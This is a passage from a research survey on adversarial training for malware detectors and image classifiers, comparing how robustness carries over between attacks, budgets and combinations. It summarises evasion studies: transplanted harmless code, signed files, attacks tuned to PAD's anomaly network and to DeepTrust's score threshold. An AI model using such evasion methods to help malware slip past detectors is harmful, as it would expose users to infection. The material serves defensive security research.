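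An attacker with twice as much code has more options, which could raise the success rate whatever the training. The main experiment helps rule this out as the full explanation, because detectors trained on REPLICANT with the whole collection faced an attacker with the same choice of code, and that attacker succeeded only 9.9% of the time. The gap between 9.9% and 91.3% must therefore come mostly from what the training left out.

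The withheld code and the training code belonged to the same transformation family, since both were transplanted harmless code. Robustness didn't carry over even within this family, so a developer can't assume that training on some transplants protects against all of them. The withheld code may have added features that the attack never changed during training, which would make it new to the detector. McFadden and colleagues don't report how much the features of the withheld and training code overlap, which would help predict which new transplants would evade the detector.

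Of the four adaptations, this seems the most practical threat on Android. An attacker doesn't need a better algorithm, since any harmless app could supply more code. McFadden and colleagues conclude that developers must keep repeating adversarial training as attackers gain capabilities.

A tester also needs a search that can benefit from the extra changes. Allowing more changes can make a particular search less successful, even though in principle it can't weaken the best possible attack. AdvDroidZero, an earlier Android attack, succeeded against unhardened detectors 51.8% of the time with a restricted set of 662 changes, but only 34.7% with the full set. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 76.6% with the restricted set to 95.5% with the full one. Someone who tested only with AdvDroidZero might have concluded that the extra changes don't help attackers.

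### Attacks on the defence mechanism

Some defences add a separate mechanism that an attack must also get past. A moving target defence, for example, regularly changes which models it uses or how it combines them, so attackers can't rely on what they learned earlier. An early evaluation on malware, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023), found that attack strategies designed for these defences raised the evasion rate by up to 50% over existing strategies.

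A 2025 study by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi is more relevant to hardened detectors because it includes PAD and the network that Li and Li trained on a mixture of attacks. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used Malscan, one of the two collections in the original PAD experiments, and developed an attack for yes/no features, designed to evade detection with as few changes as possible. They ran it for up to 10,000 steps and tuned each attack to each defence.

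The first attack on PAD ignored its second network. The altered apps fooled the malware detector every time, but the second network flagged 96.7% of them as unusual. If PAD treats flagged apps as malicious, the attack success rate (ASR) is 3.3%. When the attack also accounted for the second network, the ASR rose to 94.6%.

The table gives results for attacks that knew about the whole defence. The false positive rates are for unaltered apps.

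| Defence | False positive rate | ASR with up to 10 feature changes | ASR with up to 50 | ASR with no limit | Median changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Trained on a version of FGSM | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
| Trained on Li and Li's mixture | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |
| PAD | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |

Adversarial training made attacks harder, and the attacker typically had to change 30 features instead of 4 to evade the network trained on the mixture. But when there was no limit on changes, all the defences failed almost completely, even though the hardened ones raised two to three times as many false alarms as the undefended network.

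PAD's second network may not have helped much either. At 10 and 50 changes, PAD did worse than the network trained on the mixture, which has no second network. The two defences were also trained on different attacks, so the second network isn't necessarily the cause, but the result is similar to Tramèr and colleagues' finding that some combined defences were weaker than adversarial training alone.

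These figures greatly weaken the original claim that PAD caught more than 83.45% of altered apps under 27 attacks. Much of the difference seems to come from how thoroughly the attacks searched. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> version of PGD succeeded about 15% of the time on Malscan in Li, Cui and colleagues' tests and 69% in the newer ones. Gradient attacks had looked less dangerous to PAD than Mimicry, but most of them looked more dangerous in the retest.

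Testing with only one attack could also have ranked the defences wrongly. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack succeeded 33% of the time against the network trained on the mixture, which made that network look about twice as robust as PAD. But the new attack succeeded 97% of the time against that network and 95% of the time against PAD.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi edited feature lists but didn't rebuild the apps. When Li and Li turned edited lists back into apps, only three of eight still ran, so the attacks' success rate with working malware could be much lower. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also report 3,104 malicious test apps, but a fifth of the 11,583 malicious apps in the collection would be about 2,317. This is probably a reporting error, but it leaves some doubt about which apps the percentages describe.

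### Evasion competitions

In a competition, the people who defend a detector don't control the attacks on it. The 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) invited researchers to defend and to attack. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes an entry that won the defence challenge by diversification. It also cites an entrant's account of bypassing the contest's malware models by digitally signing the malicious files. Signing is quite different from the instruction changes, relocated code and appended bytes that Lucas and colleagues later trained on, and a tester working from a fixed list of attack families might not have thought of it.

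That is the main advantage of human attackers. But entrants choose their own changes and search methods, so a contest can rank defences without showing which kind of adaptation defeated the losing ones.

A newer contest, at the 2025 SaTML security conference, used automated attacks instead. The organizers ran the same benchmark on every Android detector with a false positive rate of at most 1%. In one track, the attack could change up to 25, 50 or 100 DREBIN features and query the detector's score without limit. In another, it altered actual apps without knowing the model or its features. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the system that won the first of these tracks. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught.

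| Detector | No attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Original DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.8% |
| DeepTrust's stronger network alone | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% | Not tested |

The paper's headline 266% improvement is the rise from 5.4% to 19.9% in the 100-feature column. This is a real gain over the other entries, but the winning detector still missed four out of five malicious apps under that attack.

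DeepTrust did much better on altered apps, where it lost less than one percentage point, though it wasn't an official entrant in that track. The attack could fool some detectors, since it reduced DREBIN to 3.8%. DeepTrust's networks were trained on edited feature lists, so the result is also an example of such training holding up against real apps. But the attacker knew very little about the detector, so the result doesn't show how DeepTrust would do against someone who had studied it.

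DeepTrust depends partly on confusing the attacker. It passes each app through a strongly hardened network, then a weakly hardened one, then the first again, and a set of rules decides which network's score it reports. An attacker who sees only that score can't tell which network produced it, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this disrupts attacks which improve step by step. The full system caught more malware at 50 and 100 changes than the strongly hardened network alone, with a lower false positive rate (1.0% against 1.7%), which gives their argument some support.

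An attacker who knew DeepTrust's rules wouldn't face this confusion. DeepTrust passes any app that both networks score below 0.5, so an attacker with white-box access could search directly for changes that bring both scores under that threshold. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't test such an attack. They also chose DeepTrust's settings by running feature attacks on validation apps with the contest's budgets. The contest then repeated that kind of attack on the finished detector, which tests only the mildest of the four adaptations.

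## How the pattern compares with image classifiers

Image researchers can usually define exactly which changes an attacker can make, which nobody can do for programs. If robustness to one attack also fails to carry over to others in image classifiers, the peculiarities of malware can't fully explain why this happens in malware detectors.

The robustness of adversarially trained image classifiers does fail to generalize, in two ways that are easy to confuse because both are called overfitting. In robust overfitting, the classifier is less robust to the training attack on new images than on the images it was trained on. In attack-specific robustness, it is less robust to other attacks than to the training attack. A classifier can have one problem without the other. The main image experiments date from 2019 to 2022, so their accuracies are a poor guide to what newer classifiers can reach, but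 their comparisons between attacks are still useful.

### Robust overfitting

Developers often train ordinary neural networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this practice is harmful in adversarial training. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, using PGD that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. During training, they tracked the robust error, which is the share of altered images that the network misclassifies.

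The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the network's parameters, was reduced after 100 passes through the training images. Robust error on test images soon dropped to 43.2%, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling.

The same thing happened on other image collections and with another limit on how much an image could be changed. An ℓ<sub>∞</sub> limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit caps the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one. The table gives robust error on test images.

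| Images | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, lowest | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, end of training | ℓ<sub>2</sub>, lowest | ℓ<sub>2</sub>, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best on images held out of training. The "lowest" figures in the table are slightly too low because the researchers used the test images to choose them. But when they chose using 1,000 held-out training images instead, a smaller network had a robust error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% from choosing with the test set.

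Other standard remedies, such as penalizing large parameters, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images, did worse than early stopping, with robust errors between 48.8% and 55.2% at the end of training. Only early stopping combined with a large set of extra images did clearly better than early stopping alone, with a robust error of 40.2%. Larger networks were more robust, but they also overfitted.

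Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% by stopping plain adversarial training early, with the same network design and test attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%, so much of its apparent advantage had come from when training stopped.

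### From one limit on pixel changes to another

A classifier with low robust error on new images may still have high error under a different attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with two attacks. The ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack could make small changes across the whole image, moving every pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 255. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack had a limit of 2,000 on the sum of all changes, so it could make large changes in a few places, such as turning about eight values from 0 to 255.

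The table shows accuracy under attack. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever attack works on each image.

| Training | No attack | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack | ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, averaged | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
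| Both, stronger one for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on the ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack gave 75% as much protection against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> changes as training on the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack itself (53.4% compared with 71.0%), but training on the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack gave only 25% as much protection against ℓ<sub>1</sub> changes as ℓ<sub>1</sub> training did.

Training a network on small rotations and shifts of the image gave it no robustness to the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack, under which it misclassified every image.

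Training on both pixel attacks helped a lot, though the combined networks scored a few points lower against each attack than the specialist trained only on that attack. If the two attacks did not conflict, a single network could reach 66.2% in the last column, the lower of the two specialists' scores against their own attacks. The better combined network reached 61.1%.

Both combined networks also classified every training image correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that a network may memorise more when it fails to find features that withstand both attacks. If so, the two kinds of overfitting are connected, because training a network to resist more kinds of attack can make robustness on new images harder to achieve.

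### A task where two kinds of robustness conflict

The same paper proves that for some data no classifier can withstand both kinds of change. In its simplified task, each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and *d* weak features. The strong feature, *x*<sub>0</sub>, matches the class with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η in class +1 or −η in class −1.

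When η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless. But the sum of 10,000 of them averages 300 in one class and −300 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack with a limit of 2η can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which turns an average sum of 300 into −300. It's too small to reverse the strong feature. An ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack with a total limit of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1, but has almost no effect on the sum. If *R*<sub>∞</sub> and *R*<sub>1</sub> are a classifier's error rates under the two attacks, the theorem is that for every classifier *f*

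$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is no better than guessing. To see why, take an example from class +1 after the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attack. Its strong feature usually still points to +1, while its weak features now point to −1. An example from class −1 after the ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack looks exactly the same. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, much as in a feature collision between malware and a harmless program.

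Tramèr and Boneh point out that the data in the theorem are far simpler than real images. Their CIFAR-10 networks did much better than the theorem's limit, so the conflict is only partial on real images.

### Training on three limits at once

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tried to reduce that conflict with a better training attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). MSD chooses the most damaging kind of change at every step, like PAD's training attack. The "stronger one for each image" method instead chooses among finished attacks, as Li and Li's mixture does for Android apps.

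They used larger limits than Tramèr and Boneh, added an ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit, and ran many attacks of each kind with ten random starts. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks | ℓ<sub>2</sub> attacks | ℓ<sub>1</sub> attacks | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ<sub>2</sub> | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
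| ℓ<sub>1</sub> | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, averaged | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, strongest for each image | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The row for ℓ<sub>1</sub> training shows how misleading it can be to test a network only with the attack used to train it. The network classified 69.1% of images correctly under its training attack, PGD, but only 7.9% when the researchers added other attacks with the same limit. Only the method of searching for adversarial examples had changed, as in McFadden and colleagues' comparison of APG with REPLICANT.

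MSD gave the best protection against an attacker who can choose among all the attacks. It also came first on handwritten digits, at 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the strongest-attack method and 34.9% for averaging. The other two methods had changed places, so a developer couldn't rely on either to be the better choice on new data.

On the digits, the strongest-attack method also had to stop early, after only four passes, because further training shifted the balance towards ℓ<sub>∞</sub> robustness and left the network vulnerable to other attacks. The stopping point can therefore affect which attacks the network resists, as well as robust overfitting.

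MSD covers only the attacks it is given, but when Maini and colleagues left ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes out of training, accuracy under the ℓ<sub>2</sub> version of PGD fell by only 2% on the digits. This is an easy test of generalization, because an ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit falls between the other two in how far it lets an attacker concentrate the changes. The test also used only PGD, which is unreliable on these digits.

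### Unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a harder test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks on eight kinds of attack, using 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They proposed using six of the attacks only for testing: ℓ<sub>1</sub> changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of an image, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. The fog and snow patterns are chosen to mislead the network as much as possible, rather than at random.

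To put attacks of different strength on one scale, they compare each network with the best result from direct training on the same attack:

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the network's accuracy under attack *A* at size ε<sub>k</sub>, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on *A* achieved at that size. If a network's six accuracies add up to 150% and the six ATA values add up to 300%, its score is 50.

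The table shows what happened as the researchers raised the limit on each pixel value in ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training.

| Limit in training (out of 255) | Accuracy with no attack | Score against ℓ<sub>∞</sub> | Mean score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
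| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, networks that were more robust to the training attack were also more robust to the others. As the limit rose from 8 to 16, the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> score rose by 6.5 points, but the mean score against unforeseen attacks fell by 4.7. A developer who looked only at the training attack would therefore have chosen a network that was worse, on average, against unforeseen attacks.

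Lower accuracy on ordinary images doesn't explain the fall. Networks trained on the largest ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes lost even more accuracy on those images, ending at 68.3%, and still had a mean score of 50.5.

The strength of the test attack mattered too. One network trained on ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes appeared to resist slight elastic warping but failed when the warping was stronger. Similarly, as the attacker added bytes, Lucas and colleagues' detectors lost protection faster against an attack left out of training than against one included in it.

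### Combined changes to images

In Tramèr and Boneh's tests of combined changes, the attacker had to split one overall limit between two kinds of change. For example, an attacker who used 30% of the allowed rotation could use only 70% of the allowed pixel change. The networks were trained on the stronger of the two attacks for each image.

| Images and changes | Accuracy when the attacker picks one kind | Accuracy when the attacker mixes them |
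|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> with rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> with rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ<sub>∞</sub> with ℓ<sub>1</sub> | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two kinds of pixel change hardly helped the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such mixing can't help at all against a linear classifier, and neural networks behave almost linearly when the changes to an image are small. Mixing pixel changes with rotation helped much more, even though the overall limit on the changes was no looser.

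The same reasoning applies to a malware detector that adds up weights. In the earlier example with a margin of 3, two families of changes at full strength lower the score by 4, which exceeds the margin, but half of each lowers it by only 2. The added danger of combining families can therefore depend on whether they share a limit, and attackers who append bytes and rename sections usually don't have to do less of one to do more of the other.

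In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combine several changes to an image and let each keep its full range. Their attack adjusts hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, can add an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> pixel attack, and searches for the most damaging order. They call training on the attack's output generalized adversarial training (GAT). The table gives accuracy on ImageNet as they added changes in the order just listed.

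| Training | No attack | 1 change | 2 changes | 4 changes | 5 changes | 5 changes and pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 76.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 25.8% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| ℓ<sub>∞</sub> pixel attack | 62.4% | 38.1% | 33.9% | 14.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| GAT | 60.0% | 51.0% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

A network adversarially trained on pixel changes handled colour changes and rotation worse than one with no adversarial training. The same comparison on CIFAR-10 gave 21.3% for the pixel-trained network and 44.2% for the other. Adversarial training on one kind of change can therefore weaken a classifier against others.

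A network trained with GAT gets 11.8% of ImageNet pictures right under all six changes, so the abstract's description of GAT as robust to "any combination" of the tested attacks is too generous. The method holds up well against the five colour and geometry changes, but its training included all of them, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar changes.

The order of the changes also mattered. The best GAT network on CIFAR-10 classified 32.3% of images correctly when the six changes came in random order and 21.8% when the attack chose the order.

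Hsiung and colleagues also compared how ten leading CIFAR-10 models ranked under a standard ℓ<sub>∞</sub> test and under their combined attacks. The rank correlations were 0.36 and 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The sample is small, but a model's rank on a single-attack leaderboard seems to be weak evidence of its general robustness.

### A 2019 comparison of defences

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) ran twelve attacks on Android malware detectors and tried four defences that earlier researchers had mostly developed for images. They conclude that every defence except adversarial training works less well on malware than on images.

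They ran no experiments on images, however, so the comparison relies on other papers' reports, which were sometimes too optimistic. Distillation, one of the four defences, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of the correct labels. It gave the malware detector no useful protection. It had seemed to protect image classifiers, but Rice and colleagues list it among the image defences that stronger attacks later defeated, so the apparent difference between malware and images came at least partly from weak tests on images.

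The study's results for adversarial training are more informative. Podschwadt and Takabi trained on a multi-step version of FGSM that rounds its result to ones and zeros. Their training formula allows only changes that keep the malware working, which they take to mean adding features. The table shows the share of malware that evaded the detector.

| Attack on the feature list | No defence | After adversarial training |
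|---|---|---|
| Training attack | 100% | 7.8% |
| Adds the most influential feature each time | 100% | 27.5% |
| Removes the most influential feature each time | 100% | 100% |
| Alternates between removing and adding | 100% | 25.5% |
| MalGAN | 77.1% | 62.5% |

This is a very clear case of attack-specific robustness, because the detector is well protected against the attack it was trained on but has no protection against removing features. The 25.5% probably overstates the detector's robustness, since an attacker who can both add and remove features could succeed every time by only removing them.

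The numbers warrant caution because they appear to come from the smaller of the study's two collections, which has 398 apps. Most of the numbers are consistent with a test set of 51 malicious apps. The attacks also edited feature lists without rebuilding the apps, so the table understates how hard it is to remove features from a working app.

### Malware and images side by side

| Condition | Image classifiers | Malware detectors | Does the pattern match? |
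|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack, new examples | Robust error rises late in training | Longer training helped MalConv, within a single pass through the data | Unsettled |
| Larger budget | Training on small changes protects poorly against large ones | True for pixel changes to file images, but hardly for relocated code | Partly |
| Other family | Partial and uneven protection, sometimes harm | Partial and uneven protection, sometimes harm | Yes |
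| Combination | More damaging, especially when the changes are of different types | More damaging in small tests | Probably |
| Adaptive attacker | A new search can remove most of the protection | A new search can do the same, and so can new material | Yes, with an extra threat |

Lucas and colleagues' results can't settle whether malware detectors show robust overfitting as image classifiers do, because their 55,000 training batches covered the training data only once. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting appeared after more than 100 passes. The detectors became more robust to the training attack on test programs as training went on, which looks like the opposite of the image result, but a single pass gave them little chance to memorise particular altered programs.

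A proper comparison would require training a malware detector for many passes and attacking a fresh set of programs after each pass. The effect seems more likely to appear in Android methods that retrain repeatedly on a growing set of altered apps than in Lucas and colleagues' single pass.

The results on larger budgets suggest that the type of change matters more than whether the input is a picture or a program. MalConv performed well against more relocated code than it was trained on, whereas Li, Akil and Bertino's image-based detector performed badly against larger pixel changes.

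For other attack families, the measure that Kang and colleagues use gives a rough comparison. Training MalConv on relocated code lowered the success rate of appended bytes by 19 points, while training on appended bytes themselves lowered it by 54, so about 35% of the protection from direct training carried over. In the other direction, the figure was 32%. For the two CIFAR-10 pixel attacks, the figures were 25% and 75%. These percentages depend on attack budgets, which nobody can match between programs and images, but they don't suggest that robustness carries over much less on malware.

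The evidence on combinations is much more limited for malware. Li and Li's hardened network did much worse against four kinds of obfuscation together than against any one of them, but that result seems to come from only 29 apps. The image experiments are larger and control the budget better, so they make it more plausible that the malware detector's drop was real.

Adaptive attackers do similar damage in both fields when they change only how they search for evasive inputs. Malware authors can also transplant harmless code that the developer left out of the hardening, and hardening on REPLICANT's output gave very little protection against this. An image test with a fixed pixel limit has no equivalent, because the limit already includes every change the attacker could make.

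### Whether malware is different in kind

An image attack can check with simple arithmetic after every step that it has stayed within the limit on how much it may change the image. A malware attack has to keep the program working, which makes training examples harder to produce. It also means that an edited feature list may not correspond to any working program, a problem that pixel attacks don't have because they edit the image directly.

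Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a gradient usually shows which small change will help an attacker. Bytes, instructions and yes/no features change in jumps. This difference is partly one of degree, because gradients can fail on images too. Most pixels in the handwritten digits are black, and networks trained on ℓ<sub>∞</sub> changes tend to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. A slight change to a black pixel then has no effect, so the gradient doesn't show that a bigger change would work. In Maini and colleagues' tests, one such network was right 61.8% of the time under a gradient-based ℓ<sub>1</sub> attack, but only 5.3% of the time under an attack that used only its predicted labels.

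Changes to images have a natural size limit that changes to programs lack. Kang and colleagues stopped strengthening their attacks when the images began to confuse people, or when even a network trained directly on the attack fell below 25% accuracy. Malware stays malicious however much harmless material its author adds. File size and the length of the detector's input set practical limits, but showing that a detector withstands 5% file growth doesn't show that it would withstand 50%.

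New attack tools also keep expanding what malware authors can do. Image classifiers face changing attacks too. Kang and colleagues mention advertisers who alter the pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. Most image research sets fixed limits on attacks for researchers' convenience, but real attackers needn't stay within them.

Robustness can be attack-specific without any of these differences. On CIFAR-10, the inputs are nearly continuous, researchers can state both limits exactly, and every altered picture is valid, yet ℓ<sub>∞</sub> training still gave little protection against ℓ<sub>1</sub> changes. The familiar problem of defending against several attacks, with larger and less well-defined sets of allowed changes, therefore explains most of the malware results. Showing that malware is different in kind would require a failure that disappears when those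 sets are defined exactly, and the failures between families persist even then.

The remedies differ more between malware detectors and image classifiers. MSD works by including every kind of change in training, but a developer can't include changes that nobody has listed. For malware, there may always be another family, or another app to copy code from.

Malware detectors also have an advantage over image classifiers. In Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, the attacker can alter examples of both classes, but developers of harmless software have no reason to make it look malicious. Suppose class +1 in their task is malware, only malware developers make changes, and the strong feature is right 99% of the time. A detector could flag a file if either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones points to malware. It would catch about 99% of malware under either attack, with false alarms on about 1.1%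 of harmless files, so the conflict that made robustness to both attacks impossible no longer applies.

This detector's malware score never falls when a feature's value rises, so it is a simple case of the monotonic design that Gimenez and colleagues propose. It still fails against an attacker who can reverse the strong feature and shift the weak ones, both at full strength, because the resulting malware looks like a harmless file.

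## Choosing a training method for wider robustness

Every method tested so far fails to protect against some attacks, so a developer has to decide which weaknesses to accept and how much effort to put into fixing the others. Training on a mixture of attacks, as PAD does, helps against combinations of those attacks. A learned attacker such as REPLICANT supplies more varied training examples than a greedy one. Holding conserved features, which malware can't do without, fixed during training has worked on PDFs. These methods require the developer either to run attacks that take a lot of computation or to know which features are conserved.

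Some newer methods use training inputs that are easier to produce or keep hardening the detector as malware changes. Others try to guarantee a verdict without sampling attacks.

### GreedyBlock

In 2024, Lucas and colleagues published GreedyBlock, an improved version of their Greedy method that puts the misleading bytes in contiguous blocks instead of scattering them through the file. In each training batch it changes one file:

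1. The developer's budget, between 0.25% and 3% of the file, sets how many bytes to change. The method splits them into one to five equal blocks. With a budget of 1% and five blocks, a 500,000-byte file gets five blocks of 1,000 bytes.
2. It estimates how much each byte contributes to the detector's verdict and places the blocks where that influence is greatest.
3. It fills the blocks with random values, then uses the detector's gradients to find values that raise the loss. It repeats this up to ten times, stopping early if the verdict flips.
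4. The detector trains on the changed file with its original label.

The blocks overwrite the file's existing contents, so the file usually won't run. Overwriting them avoids the slow analysis of machine code that real attacks need.

The researchers also added dropout, which sets a random part of the network's input or internal values to zero during training so that the network can't depend on a few bytes. They altered only one file per batch instead of half the files, and trained for up to three passes through the data.

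The table compares the most robust detector from each kind of training. The first seven rows give attack success rates, and the clean TPR is at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Attack and budget | Greedy | IPR, Disp and Kreuk together | GreedyBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| Disp, 1% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| Disp, 3% | 69% | 12% | 10% |
| Disp, 5% | 79% | 21% | 16% |
| Kreuk, 1% | 49% | 9% | 8% |
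| Kreuk, 3% | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Kreuk, 5% | 70% | 33% | 17% |
| Clean TPR | 76% | 91% | 96% |
| Training time | 2 days | 173 days | 11 days |

Training with GreedyBlock did better than training on all three real attacks, and took about a sixteenth of the time. The paper's summary says the strongest attack's success rate fell from 100% to under 20%, with a clean TPR above 95%. For MalConv, it fell from 99% to 17%. For AvastNet, the reported results show a fall from 100% to 12%, although the accompanying text implies it fell to 29%.

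The GreedyBlock detector wasn't trained on examples from any of the three attacks, but the researchers grouped bytes into blocks specifically to imitate two of them, Disp and Kreuk. IPR is a better test because it replaces instructions wherever they occur. Its success rate fell from 26% to 10%, close to the 7% achieved by training on IPR itself. Nobody has reported how a GreedyBlock detector handles changes to headers or section names.

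The results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers trained 375 detectors with different settings and picked the best using the same attacks and 100 programs that produced the results. Attacking the chosen detector with new programs would give a fairer estimate. They did check that training on blocks hadn't made the detector vulnerable to changes of one to five bytes, but only 1 of 214 such attacks had evaded even the original detector.

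Finding good settings can take longer than training. Of the 375 detectors, 129 had a clean TPR below 80%, which is the first sign of failure to look for. Attacking all 375 took several months, so Lucas and colleagues predicted robustness from quicker measurements. These included how often the Kreuk attack succeeded, which takes about 5 seconds per program to test, compared with 487 for Disp and 908 for IPR. Attacking only the top tenth of the predicted ranking nearly always found the best detector.

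These predictions are better for discarding poor detectors than for choosing among good ones. In the version that saved the most training, the correlation between predicted and measured robustness was only 0.06 among the last 12 candidates. The predictor also learns from the success of known attacks, so it can't be relied on to identify a detector that would withstand a new one.

### Why GreedyBlock's broken files helped

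Training on feature vectors edited by PGD gave a Windows detector almost no protection against real altered programs, so it's surprising that training on files that don't run works so well here. The most likely reason is that GreedyBlock's changes resemble real attacks in the ways that affect MalConv's output. MalConv classifies a file from its bytes, so a block of misleading bytes is much the same input whether or not the file runs. PGD's edited vectors had little in common with the real attack.

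The blocks also mislead the detector in its current state. Training on random bytes barely helped MalConv, even when those bytes were in the same place as an attacker's.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the improvements over Greedy. Detectors trained with a block budget of zero had low robustness, so dropout and extra training weren't enough by themselves. But Lucas and colleagues didn't try scattered bytes with the new dropout and training schedule, so it's uncertain how much the blocks contributed. High dropout on the input tended to reduce robustness.

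### Phantomware's synthetic malware

Phantomware, a more recent method, also does not need working programs, but Rullo designed it for a different problem, improving detection of a new malware family when only a few samples exist. It works on MalConv's internal representation, the 128 numbers that the network computes from a file before its last layer classifies the file.

Phantomware picks harmless files that lie either close to the new malware in this representation or at the outer edge of the harmless files. It then moves each one towards the malware:

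$$\tilde m = g + \alpha\Delta$$

Here *g* is the representation of a harmless file, and Δ is the average malware representation minus the average harmless one, with more weight on the numbers that best separate the two groups. The method draws α at random between 0.1 and 1. If *g* = (1, 4), Δ = (3, 0.1) and α = 0.5, the synthetic malware is (2.5, 4.05). No actual file needs to have that representation. The developer labels the synthetic example malicious and retrains only the network's last layer.

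Rullo simulated an outbreak for each of 57 malware families, with five known samples for training and the ten newest for testing. The original MalConv caught 510 of the 570 test samples. Phantomware raised this to 558 with 50 synthetic examples per family. Using 500 per family did no better.

None of the training examples came from the eleven attacks in Rullo's test on altered programs, so the 96% detection rate is evidence about unseen attacks. But that rate was measured at a higher false positive rate, and because the test only replayed existing files, it provides little evidence about an attacker who can respond to the new detector.

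Phantomware takes about six minutes per family, most of it spent choosing the harmless files. Running all eleven attacks took 655 minutes (nearly 11 hours), though Rullo reports about 7 hours. Detectors fine-tuned on those attacks' output detected new samples about as well as with Phantomware for most families, and also raised false alarms.

Because only the last layer changes, no number of synthetic examples can resolve a feature collision in the internal representation.

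### Updates that preserve hardening

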